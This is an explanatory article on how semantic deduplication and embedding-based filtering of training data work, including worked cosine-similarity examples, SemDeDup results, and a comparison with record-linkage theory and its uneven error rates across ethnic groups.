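# How embedding-based deduplication and filtering of training data shapes model behavior

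## What deduplication and filtering do to a training set

Deduplication removes repeated items from a training set and keeps one copy of each. Filtering removes items that fall below some standard, such as spam pages. Both can work on the raw text or images, or on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to items so that similar items get similar lists. Semantic deduplication finds groups of items whose embeddings are more similar than a set threshold and keeps one item from each group. An embedding-based filter keeps or drops each item according to a score computed from its embedding. These methods can find repeats that share hardly any wording, but they also make the content of the training set depend on how another model measures similarity or quality.

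### From web crawl to training set

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, attributes most of a model's knowledge and general language ability to this stage. Four of those models trained on 22 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples that show it how to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, the basic form, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and a dataset often holds thousands to millions of such pairs, as Zhou, He and colleagues describe in *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). Many developers now add a stage of training on curated text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and end with reinforcement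 learning, which rewards good outputs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are usually called "post-training".

Most pretraining text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for each step of the web pipeline behind an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The pipeline began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

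| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | HTML markup | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages that repeat themselves, non-English text | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring removal | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

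The team then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality score, and decided how often the model should see each group. One of their example schedules discards the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. So the pipeline removes nearly all of the web's repetition, then adds some back where the developers choose.

Other pipelines use roughly the same steps. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering, which removes abusive text. A simple early step can remove more documents than all the later steps combined. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of crawled documents pass a common test for English, so an English-only dataset loses the other 60% before quality filtering.

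None of the deduplication steps in the Olmo 3 web pipeline uses embeddings. Outsiders often cannot tell whether deduplication for commercial models uses them. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists "deduplication and classification" among its cleaning methods in its public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 but gives no further detail.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A toy case in two dimensions shows how a computer compares embeddings. Suppose an embedding model gives a guide to renewing a passport the list (3, 4), a second passport guide in different words (4, 3), and a recipe for tuna pasta (4, −3). Each list describes an arrow drawn from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

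cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

All three arrows have length 5, so the two passport guides score (3·4 + 4·3) / 25 = 0.96. The first guide and the recipe score (3·4 − 4·3) / 25 = 0, which means their arrows are at right angles. The second guide and the recipe score 0.28. Length doesn't affect the score, so (6, 8) would score exactly 1 against (3, 4).

Semantic deduplication would delete one of the two guides at a threshold of 0.95 but keep both at 0.97. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same, and the result still depends on the threshold someone chooses.

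### Exact, fuzzy and semantic duplicates

Exact duplicates match character for character. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. Software can find matching documents by computing a hash of each one (a short code that is the same for identical texts) and looking for repeated codes. Finding repeated passages inside longer documents requires a sorted index of the whole dataset, which puts identical passages next to each other.

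Fuzzy duplicates are documents that differ in a few words. For example, C4 contains two adverts for Condor flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, with the same sentences around the place names and dates. The standard way to measure the similarity of such pairs is to split each document into short overlapping runs of tokens, then divide the number of distinct runs the two share by the number that appear in either. The result is the Jaccard index, which is 0.5 if the documents share three of six distinct runs.

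Developers can't feasibly compute the Jaccard index for every pair among billions of documents, so they estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each run in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per document, in effect 450 groups of 20, and flagged a pair if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group. A pair with Jaccard index s is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This is about 2% at s = 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and over 99% at 0.8, so the procedure behaves almost like a sharp threshold. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia among the models whose developers removed near-duplicates in this general way.

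Deduplication can treat two different items as duplicates even without embeddings, an error statisticians call a false match. Lee and colleagues' examples of duplicates include a Halifax advert and a Maui advert, though the Maui one is of no use to someone in Halifax. They also include two Wikipedia articles that share a template but cover different categories of the Hum Awards.

Semantic duplicates share meaning without sharing much text. NVIDIA, whose NeMo Curator software offers all three kinds of deduplication, gives paraphrases and translations as the typical cases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give a programming example in which a test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does this by a different method. They count two items as semantic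 duplicates if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. String methods almost never find these duplicates. The team tested published cleaning procedures on the pairs it had confirmed. The best single procedure removed 6.5% of them, and MinHash combined with a check for shared 13-token runs removed less than 0.1%.

Other authors use the term more loosely. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with two adverts for sports shoes, one promising comfort, speed and style, the other durability and breathability. The adverts share a topic and a purpose but could easily be for different shoes. A deduplication program has no access to that distinction because it uses only one similarity score per pair, which is a rough guide. Among the programming pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, the share of true duplicates rose from near zero at the lowest similarity scores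 to between 60% and 85% above a cosine similarity of 0.8. Up to 40% of the closest pairs were therefore not true duplicates. These figures come from one embedding model and two sets of programming problems, and they could be quite different for news or conversation.

### Why developers remove duplicates

The simplest reason to deduplicate is that smaller datasets are cheaper to train on. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication shrank standard datasets by up to 19% without making models worse at predicting text, and it sometimes made them better.

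The second reason is memorization, in which a model reproduces passages of its training data word for word. This can expose private details such as phone numbers. In the same study, over 1% of the tokens that a model produced without a prompt belonged to memorized passages, and deduplication cut that rate tenfold. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which memorization grew faster than the number of copies, and models seldom memorized text that appeared rarely. According to *Merlin* (2026), the work on mosaic memory found that fuzzy copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorization but cautions that no method catches every duplicate at this scale, partly because people can reasonably define a duplicate in different ways.

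Test questions can also leak into the training data, in which case a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. Lee and colleagues found that over 4% of the validation examples in standard datasets overlapped with the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates in the data behind Olmo 3, and found at least one for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces. When they fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. The gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data.

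That last study strongly supports searching for semantic copies of test questions. It gives weaker support for removing semantic duplicates in general, because texts that were merely similar did not distort the measurement. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that near duplicates may be worth keeping where they cluster around valuable material, and Ettinger and colleagues treat a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages from deduplication, but they measured prediction, memorization and overlap, and did not check whose writing was removed.

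### Comparing with neighbors, comparing with a standard

Deduplication compares a page with other pages, while filtering compares it with a standard, so the two can remove different pages from the same set. Suppose a filter scores the passport guides and the recipe by their cosine similarity to a reference embedding, (0, 1), which might be the average embedding of pages the developers consider useful, and keeps everything above 0.5. The guides score 0.8 and 0.6, and the recipe scores −0.6. The filter therefore keeps both guides and drops the recipe, whereas deduplication at a threshold of 0.95 drops one guide and keeps the recipe.

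Deduplication can remove even a good page if the collection contains a similar one. Pipelines differ in which copy they keep. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages. *K2-Horizon* ranks its sources, with Wikipedia near the top and general web crawls at the bottom, and keeps the copy from the higher-ranked source.

A filter scores each page independently of the others, but the cutoff can depend on the other pages. Ettinger and colleagues rank pages by percentile within each topic, so a score that passes in one topic can be too low in another. Developers also choose the standard itself. The K2 team rated web pages with three classifiers and used the highest rating, which lets in pages that only one classifier favored. It also kept machine-written mathematics with wrong answers, reasoning that most of the steps were still valid and that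 strict checking would reduce diversity. Even standards that seem uncontroversial can have harmful side effects. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic text also removed text in minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

### What "model values" means

Here a model's values are its tendencies in moral, political and safety-relevant choices, as measured by tests. The term covers patterns in output, such as which requests the model refuses and which side of an argument it develops more fully, and does not assume that the model has convictions.

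Some of these tests count refusals. In one Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of coding requests that violate the company's policies, such as requests for malware, and helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. Other tests measure balance. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and has another model grade whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9%, compared with 86.2% for its predecessor. *VAL-Bench* (2025) argues that most safety tests check only whether a model follows rules. It tests instead whether a model holds the same position when a question about a disputed issue is framed from one side and then from the other.

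The results depend heavily on how researchers ask. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of the political test with no added instructions, and in 60.2% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. Khetan and Khetan (2026) found in *PoliticsBench* that models expressed values more strongly in role-play scenarios than in response to direct political questions, but rewording a scenario changed the answers more in its later stages. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that their training data caused the difference.

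Researchers can learn which people and subjects a deduplication or filtering procedure drops, and which of the remaining ones gain weight, by counting items before and after, without training anything. Learning whether the procedure changes the model is harder, because it requires training two models that differ only in that procedure and running the same tests on both. If the procedure was applied to pretraining data, the difference must also persist through post-training to affect the final model, and Anthropic's post-training explicitly aims at the values in a written constitution.

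## How semantic deduplication works

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most of the pipelines below use or adapt. The team, mostly at Meta, tested it on web images and English web text. The method has five steps.

1. A pretrained model turns each item into an embedding. For images the team used CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. For text they ran each document through a small language model, OPT-125M, and took the numbers in its last layer at the document's final token.
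2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each item to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average position of its items, and repeats until the centers stop moving. The team used 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for text.
3. Within each cluster, the software computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It never compares items from different clusters.
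4. Two items count as duplicates if their similarity is above 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the developers choose. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95.
5. From each group of duplicates, the software keeps the item least similar to the cluster's center and deletes the rest.

The image version ignores captions. If two websites show the same product photo with different descriptions, one description disappears along with its photo.

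In the last step, the team's code sorts each cluster from least to most similar to the center, then deletes every item that is too similar to any item earlier in the order. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the guide to this feature of its NeMo Curator software, confirms that the software can therefore delete an item for matching another item that it also deletes.

### A worked example

In this example, six invented documents each have a two-dimensional embedding of length 1, so a single angle describes each one. The cosine similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between them. With ε = 0.05, any two documents within about 18° of each other count as duplicates. K-means has produced two clusters, with centers at 26° and 96°. The table ranks the documents in each cluster from farthest from the center to closest.

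| Document | Angle | Distance from center | Highest similarity to an item above it in its cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cluster 1* | | | | |
| Student visa guide | 60° | 34° | none above | kept |
| Renewing a passport online | 0° | 26° | 0.50 | kept |
| Renewing a passport by mail | 15° | 11° | 0.97 | deleted |
| Replacing a lost passport | 30° | 4° | 0.97 | deleted |
| *Cluster 2* | | | | |
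| Second student visa guide | 72° | 24° | none above | kept |
| Finding student housing abroad | 120° | 24° | 0.67 | kept |

Deduplication removes the mail renewal guide because it is close to the online renewal guide. It removes the lost-passport guide because it is close to the mail renewal guide, even though that guide is also removed. The lost-passport guide's similarity to the nearest surviving document is 0.87, well below the threshold, and no remaining document explains how to replace a lost passport.

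The software keeps both visa guides. They are the most similar pair of the six, only 12° apart with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the software never compares them because they are in different clusters.

The ranking also affects which guides the software keeps. If it kept the item closest to the center instead, it would leave the lost-passport guide and remove both renewal guides. A random ranking could keep one or two of the three passport guides, depending on which came first.

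### What clustering saves and what it misses

Comparing every item with every other takes about n² similarity computations for n items. Abbas and colleagues used LAION-440M, which contains 440 million image–caption pairs from the web, so n² is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷. Dividing the items into k equal clusters and comparing only within each cluster takes k × (n/k)² = n²/k computations, or about 4 × 10¹² with 50,000 clusters. Real clusters are uneven, which raises the total somewhat. In LAION-440M, the average cluster held 8,748 images, but a few held more than 300,000.

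The whole procedure took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 GPU-hours to train one CLIP model on the full dataset. Deduplication therefore saves compute overall if it shortens training by more than about 1%.

Comparing items only within their own cluster misses pairs like the two visa guides. To estimate how many, Abbas and colleagues sampled 2,000 clusters and also compared their items with those in the 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup had found about 95% of the pairs above the threshold when ε was set to keep 63% of the data, and 89% when it was set to keep 40%. These percentages don't measure how many of the pairs of pictures were real duplicates.

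Changing the number of clusters, k, also changes which items are kept. When the team cut LAION-440M to half its size with different values of k, any two of the resulting datasets shared only 90% to 92% of their images, so the choice of k affected whether tens of millions of images were kept. It had little effect on accuracy. In a similar comparison at 40% of the data, models trained on different versions scored between 66.6% and 67.1% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs.

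### How developers choose ε

Abbas and colleagues set ε by hand to reach a target dataset size. After clustering, they tried two values of ε on 10% of the clusters, saw how much data each left, and interpolated to find the value that would give the target size.

| ε | Similarity threshold | Share of images left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00095 | 0.999 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 72% |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 63% |
| 0.124 | 0.876 | 50% |
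| 0.165 | 0.835 | 40% |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 20% |

This procedure does not measure how often the software deletes an item that was not a duplicate. A developer who wants to remove half the data can find a value of ε that does so, whether or not half the data is redundant.

What counts as a duplicate changes as the value increases. At the smallest values, the team found copies of one picture with different margins, crops or color filters. At larger values, they increasingly found different pictures of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. They call such pairs "semantically redundant", explicitly distinguishing them from semantic duplicates, and argue that each further picture of this kind adds less information. That is plausible for a model learning to recognize dogs, but whether it holds depends on what the model is supposed to learn.

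A threshold that works for one dataset may not work for another. Keeping a given share of the data required a different ε for web text than for images, partly because a different model produced the embeddings. NVIDIA sets ε to 0.01 by default but uses 0.07 in several of its examples. It recommends choosing a threshold after running the clustering and comparison and looking at how the similarities are distributed. NVIDIA also advises using models trained to embed sentences instead of general text generators such as OPT and GPT. The original text experiments used an OPT model, so their results, good or bad, may not carry over to current tools.

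Some developers now set thresholds more carefully. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports thresholds set by dataset for four image datasets in the pipeline for Tencent's Hunyuan models: 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science and engineering pages, and 0.93 for both tables and photographs containing text. Tencent chose these by analyzing samples before deduplication, a step that could in principle measure errors. *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the single cutoff with a vote based on several similarity links.

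### Which copy to keep

Keeping the item least similar to the center favors unusual versions. NVIDIA calls this option "hard" and makes it the default. The alternatives are "easy", which keeps the most typical item, and "random".

Abbas and colleagues tested all three rules by cutting LAION-440M to 40% of its size and training a CLIP model on each version. ImageNet accuracy was 66.90% when they kept the least typical images, 66.90% with random ones and 66.73% with the most typical. The choice of rule made little difference to object recognition. It could still matter for other purposes, because the three versions can contain different people, places and captions even if the resulting models recognize objects equally well. Other methods choose the copy differently. NVIDIA's video pipeline keeps the one with the highest resolution, and *FairDeDup* (2024) adapts SemDeDup to use written descriptions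 of demographic groups.

### The original results

The best-known result of the 2023 work is that semantic deduplication could remove half of LAION-440M with little effect on accuracy. A CLIP model trained on the full dataset scored 68.74% on ImageNet, and one trained on the deduplicated half scored 68.27%. Both models made 32 passes over their data, so the second needed half as many training steps. Removing images at random reduced accuracy more. A model trained on a random 60% of the dataset scored 66.12%.

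When SemDeDup kept 63% of the data, the ImageNet score barely changed, and average accuracy across 24 tests rose from 54.1% to 55.7%. Results on individual tests were noisy. Accuracy at reading handwritten digits rose from 33% to 49%, but deleting a random 20% of the data also raised it, to 44%. Accuracy at classifying aerial photographs fell from 58% to 51%.

One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. With so many copies of each, a model probably learns little or nothing from one more.

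The text experiments used parts of the C4 web dataset to train models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Results were measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The benefits were smaller for text. After one pass over the 80% of the data that SemDeDup kept, the 125-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 49.0 on the main validation texts, which was better than the 50.7 for a random 80% but worse than the 47.1 for the full data.

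Training on the smaller dataset saved compute when models went over it more than once. These models reached the full-data model's perplexity with 10% to 15% less compute, and the savings were greatest when much of the data had been deleted. Abbas and colleagues attribute the modest gains partly to C4, whose creators had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages.

SemDeDup compares less favorably with ordinary near-duplicate removal than the paper suggests. When both methods removed about 4% of C4, perplexity was practically the same, at 47.2 for SemDeDup and 47.3 for the MinHash method of Lee and colleagues. According to one figure caption, SemDeDup can match that MinHash result while keeping only 80% of the data, but the paper's tables list a perplexity of 49.0 for SemDeDup at that size, against 47.3 for MinHash.

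Later work also casts doubt on the benefit for text that has already been through MinHash. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to build training sets, applied SemDeDup to such text and trained a model with about a billion parameters. The model scored 27.1 on the project's main average of language tasks, compared with 27.5 without SemDeDup. The team could not study variation between training runs thoroughly, so the small drop may be due to chance. A simple classifier that selected high-quality pages raised the score to 30.2. *D4* (2023), which builds on SemDeDup, offers the likely explanation that aggressive MinHash settings might remove more of the templated pages and leave less for SemDeDup to remove.

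All these experiments measured capability or perplexity, and none tested model values. A small drop in ImageNet performance is good evidence that a model can still learn object recognition from the remaining pictures, but very weak evidence about anything else it might have learned from the deleted ones.

### What the text experiments removed

Abbas and colleagues printed samples from two of the 11,000 text clusters. The first consists mostly of placeholder pages that differ only in a person's name, such as "You are visiting the placeholder page for Wells Williams" and the same sentence for Mathew Barrett and Marcus Slatar. Exact matching misses these pages because the names differ, but a model learns almost nothing from reading the sentence again. These pages were among the first removed. In the sample from the dataset cut to 90%, the only page left is a notice telling visitors that they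 already have an account.

The second cluster is mostly about sports shoes. With 90% of the data left, the sample includes several sellers of Nike basketball shoes, a description of how Adidas divides its collections, and a product page for a Kyrie Irving shoe. With 20% left, it contains only a list of cheap Jordans from China and an item about Cristiano Ronaldo's Nike winter collection.

These pages shared a theme but not a template, and at high values of ε the theme was enough for them to count as duplicates. Losing shoe advertisements probably matters little, but the embeddings of ten accounts of the same illness, or ten arguments about the same law, could be as close together as those of pages from ten shoe shops. Whether they are depends on the embedding model, and we can't tell from two clusters of commercial and placeholder pages.

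### Use since 2025

The clearest recent examples come from images and video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes NVIDIA's models for simulating physical scenes, which learn from video. NVIDIA used SemDeDup's method with 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of the training clips. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which covers a later generation of the models, reports removing 4.23% of a different kind of data, a collection of instructions and answers, most of them about an image or video, using a threshold of 0.95.

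Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Most of the second collection came from a set that NVIDIA had already curated, while the clips came from a huge amount of raw video. The newer pipeline also embeds the text together with the picture, so it can keep two questions about the same photo if they differ in meaning. The original image version of SemDeDup would have kept only one. For the images and videos used to train Cosmos 3 to generate scenes, NVIDIA again compared embeddings within clusters, this time with 20,000 clusters for each medium.

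The highest removal rate, roughly 80%, comes from text and combines two deduplication steps. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) selected about 21 million web documents on manufacturing, then ran MinHash followed by SemDeDup with a threshold of 0.85, which left about 4.5 million. The source dataset, FineWeb, had been deduplicated only within each crawl of the web, so a page that appeared in several crawls could be present several times. Much of the 80% may therefore have been ordinary copies that could be found without embeddings.

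Training on the smaller set took 33% less time. Average scores for recognizing technical terms and other entities rose slightly, from 82.45 to 82.63. Armingaud and Besançon credit SemDeDup, but they compared all the data with the data left after both steps, so the effect of SemDeDup can't be separated from that of MinHash.

For Hunyuan, Hu and colleagues give no removal rate, but they report the share of images with at least one match above the threshold. In a sample of 100,000 images from each dataset, this was 9% for photographs containing text, 25% for web pages, 33% for science and engineering pages and 70% for tables. These figures are upper limits on removal, because the pipeline keeps images without a match and normally keeps at least one member of each group. It can also check text in the images before it accepts a match. A quarter of the table images had 50 or more matches. Tables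 on different subjects can look much alike, which may be why Tencent uses a stricter threshold for them than for web pages.

Developers of large language models disclose less. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a 355-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. According to an online summary of the report, *GLM 4.5 Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding (ARC) Foundation Models*, the developers used SemDeDup to remove automatically generated web pages that MinHash had missed. The 2023 text experiments support this use more than any other. *GLM-5* (2026) builds on the same data pipeline and adds a classifier that uses sentence embeddings to find more high-quality pages.

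Other developers still rely on matching text, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes exact matching followed by MinHash, then a final check that counts how many tokens would have to change to turn one document into the other. The developers skipped that check for some very repetitive groups and very long documents, and they acknowledge accepting some wrongful deletions in return for speed.

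## Deduplication as record linkage, and its two kinds of error

Record linkage is the practice of deciding which records refer to the same person. Statistical agencies had to find duplicate records long before language models existed. A hospital system, for example, may hold several records for one patient, under different addresses and without a reliable identity number. Linkage can produce a false match, which joins the records of two different people, or a missed match, which leaves one person's records separate.

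Semantic deduplication can make the same two kinds of error. A false match deletes an item that was not a duplicate. A missed match leaves an extra copy in the training set, so its content counts twice. Record linkage has a theory of how these errors trade off, and researchers have measured which people they affect.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The standard theory dates from 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, compare two records field by field and note the pattern of agreement, such as "same surname, same birth date, different postcode". Two probabilities then measure how informative the pattern is:

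- m is the probability of this pattern if the records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability of this pattern if they belong to different people.

The weight of the pair is log(m/u), which is positive if the pattern is more common among true matches than among non-matches, and negative if it is less common. If errors and coincidences in each field are independent of those in the others, the weight of the pair is the sum of the weights of its fields.

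The software links pairs whose weight is above an upper threshold and rejects pairs whose weight is below a lower one. Pairs in between are "possible links", which a person has to check. The statistician chooses in advance how often the software may link a pair that does not match and how often it may reject a pair that does, and these two error rates determine the thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any feasible choice of these rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided, which matters because manual checking is expensive. They also noted that someone who accepts high enough error rates can set the two thresholds equal, so that no pairs need checking.

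In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) used the values of m and u below to link about 417,000 English hospital admission records. The weights follow from these values. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u), and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
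|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Service (NHS) number | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 16.46 | −3.32 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | 16.05 | −1.64 |
| Hospital's own patient number | 0.62 | 0.00002 | 14.92 | −1.40 |
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.03226 | 4.88 | −4.27 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | 4.19 | −3.40 |
| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.08333 | 3.50 | −3.93 |
| Sex | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −2.32 |

Suppose a patient moves house and goes to a different hospital. The NHS number, sex and date of birth agree, but the postcode and hospital number do not, so the total match weight is about 26.8. This pattern is 2^26.8, or roughly 119 million, times as likely if the two records belong to the same patient as if they belong to different patients. The ratio has to be large because 417,000 records form about 87 billion pairs, nearly all of them from different people. A false-match rate of one in a million would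 still produce about 87,000 false matches.

Twin sisters who live together would score nearly 25, because their sex, date of birth and postcode agree and only their two patient numbers differ. This total is misleading because adding the scores assumes that the fields agree independently, and twins don't share a birthday and an address by coincidence. It is also above the team's final cutoff of 21.5, so the total alone would not keep the sisters apart. In its reference data, the team linked records with different NHS numbers only if the total was above 35 and nothing indicated a multiple birth.

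The team chose 21.5 after trying cutoffs of 10, 20 and 30 and manually reviewing the kinds of links each one added. Moving the cutoff reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For records from 1998 to 2003, the relaxed setting gave 3.7% false matches and 2.3% missed matches, while the strict one gave 2.5% and 6.8%.

### The same parts in semantic deduplication

| Record linkage | Semantic deduplication |
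|---|---|
| Pattern of agreement across several fields | One cosine similarity |
| Estimates of m and u | Usually none |
| Weight log(m/u) | The similarity itself |
| Two thresholds, set for chosen error rates | One threshold, 1 − ε, often set for a target dataset size |
| People check the pairs in between | Usually no one checks |
| Blocking: comparing records only within preselected groups | K-means clustering |

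A single similarity threshold can be a valid Fellegi-Sunter rule with an empty middle band, because any score that always rises with m/u gives the same decisions as the weight. Cosine similarity is such a score if a higher value always means stronger evidence of duplication and a given value means equally strong evidence for every kind of content.

The second condition probably fails often. In the Fellegi-Sunter model, agreement on a rare surname gets a larger weight than agreement on a common one. If m is 0.95 for both, agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has adds log₂(0.95/0.01), or 6.6, while agreement on one that one person in 100,000 has adds 16.5. A fixed similarity threshold makes no such adjustment, so a similarity of 0.95 counts the same on every topic, although it is much weaker evidence of duplication where all the pages resemble each other than where almost none do.

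Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, distinguish two qualities that a field used to link records needs. Reliability means the field tends to agree when the records match, and low reliability leads to missed matches. Discriminatory power means the field seldom agrees when the records don't match, and low discriminatory power leads to false matches. An embedding model also needs both qualities, because it has to place two versions of one text close together and keep different texts apart. It can be good at one and poor at the other, and the balance can vary between languages or subjects.

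People choose record linkage thresholds less scientifically than the 1969 theory suggests. Kamat and Gutman call the choice subjective, and the hospital team began by looking at a histogram, but it then checked the links. Statistics Canada measures the accuracy of all its linkages with manual review or a statistical model, including routine jobs such as removing duplicates from a survey list, according to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024).

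Deduplication pipelines usually skip this step. In a typical case, *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) set the SemDeDup threshold by hand to keep 63% of one image dataset and 80% of another. NVIDIA's guide goes straight from finding pairs above the threshold to removing them. The closest thing to a middle band is the vote in *CuraWeb*, which can keep borderline pages that a hard cutoff would delete, though no person reviews the uncertain cases.

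Fellegi and Sunter showed that blocking lowers the false-match rate and raises the missed-match rate, because the software never compares some pairs that it would have linked, whether wrongly or correctly. K-means clustering has the same effect. It kept the two student visa guides in the earlier example from being matched, and it would have done the same for two different guides that looked alike.

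Linkage teams often reduce the number of missed pairs by blocking twice. Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error*, compared pairs of Australian health records that shared either a date of birth or a first initial and a similar-sounding surname, so a misspelled name did not rule out a comparison. SemDeDup clusters only once. A second clustering with different starting centers would recover some of the missed pairs, but it would take more compute and add false matches.

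### Where the analogy fails

Two hospital records either belong to the same patient or they don't, even if no one can find out, but whether two training examples, such as the golden retriever photographs described earlier, are duplicates depends on what the model is supposed to learn. An error rate for deduplication therefore needs a stated purpose. For a study of model values, two texts are distinct if they would teach the model different things about how to respond or what to believe.

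Reviewers can disagree about whether two records match even when a true answer exists. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers judge each of 62,000 pairs of patient records from Indiana. The reviewers agreed on 96.1% of the pairs, and a third person settled the rest. Agreement about documents would probably be lower, because reviewers could differ about what counts as a duplicate as well as about the facts.

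Identity is also transitive. If records 1 and 2 belong to the same person, and records 2 and 3 do too, then records 1 and 3 must also match. *Semi-supervised clustering for de-duplication* (2018) relies on this property to treat sets of duplicate records as clusters. Similarity is not transitive. In the earlier passport example, the mail renewal guide matched both the online guide and the lost-passport guide, but those two did not match each other.

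Following chains of matches can make the results much better or much worse. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) tested software that merges every chain and measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if either kind of error is common. On the Cora dataset, where 99.7% of matches were correct in validation, merging raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by recovering links the software had missed. On two other datasets, F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values joined unrelated records into enormous groups. SemDeDup is less exposed to this problem because it always keeps at least one item from a chain and may keep several, though it did delete the lost-passport guide through a chain.

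Wrong links also have different consequences. Wrongly linking two patients' records can be dangerous, but both records still exist and someone can separate them later. In deduplication, a wrong link deletes an item from the training set, so the model is never trained on it.

### Uneven errors in human records

Health researchers can measure linkage errors when they have a trusted set of identities to compare with. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that England used to link hospital records. The test used 166,406 admissions from a British registry of children's intensive care, whose staff resolve uncertain matches by hand. The rules falsely matched 0.2% of the 77,810 admission records that had no true match and missed 4.1% of the 88,596 that had one.

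Both errors were more common for children from several ethnic minorities. The table gives odds ratios relative to White children, adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and type of admission, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 2 means the odds of an error were twice as high.

| Ethnic group | At least one false match | At least one missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.16 (1.51–6.62) | 1.35 (1.03–1.77) |
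| Black | 4.12 (1.81–9.38) | 3.59 (2.84–4.53) |
| Other | 3.23 (1.93–5.39) | 2.38 (2.07–2.73) |

The ranges for false matches are wide because these errors affected only 11 Black children and 34 White children. The missed-match results are based on far more cases. In about three-quarters of the false matches, the NHS number was missing or different, so the rules matched records on weaker evidence, such as a shared postcode.

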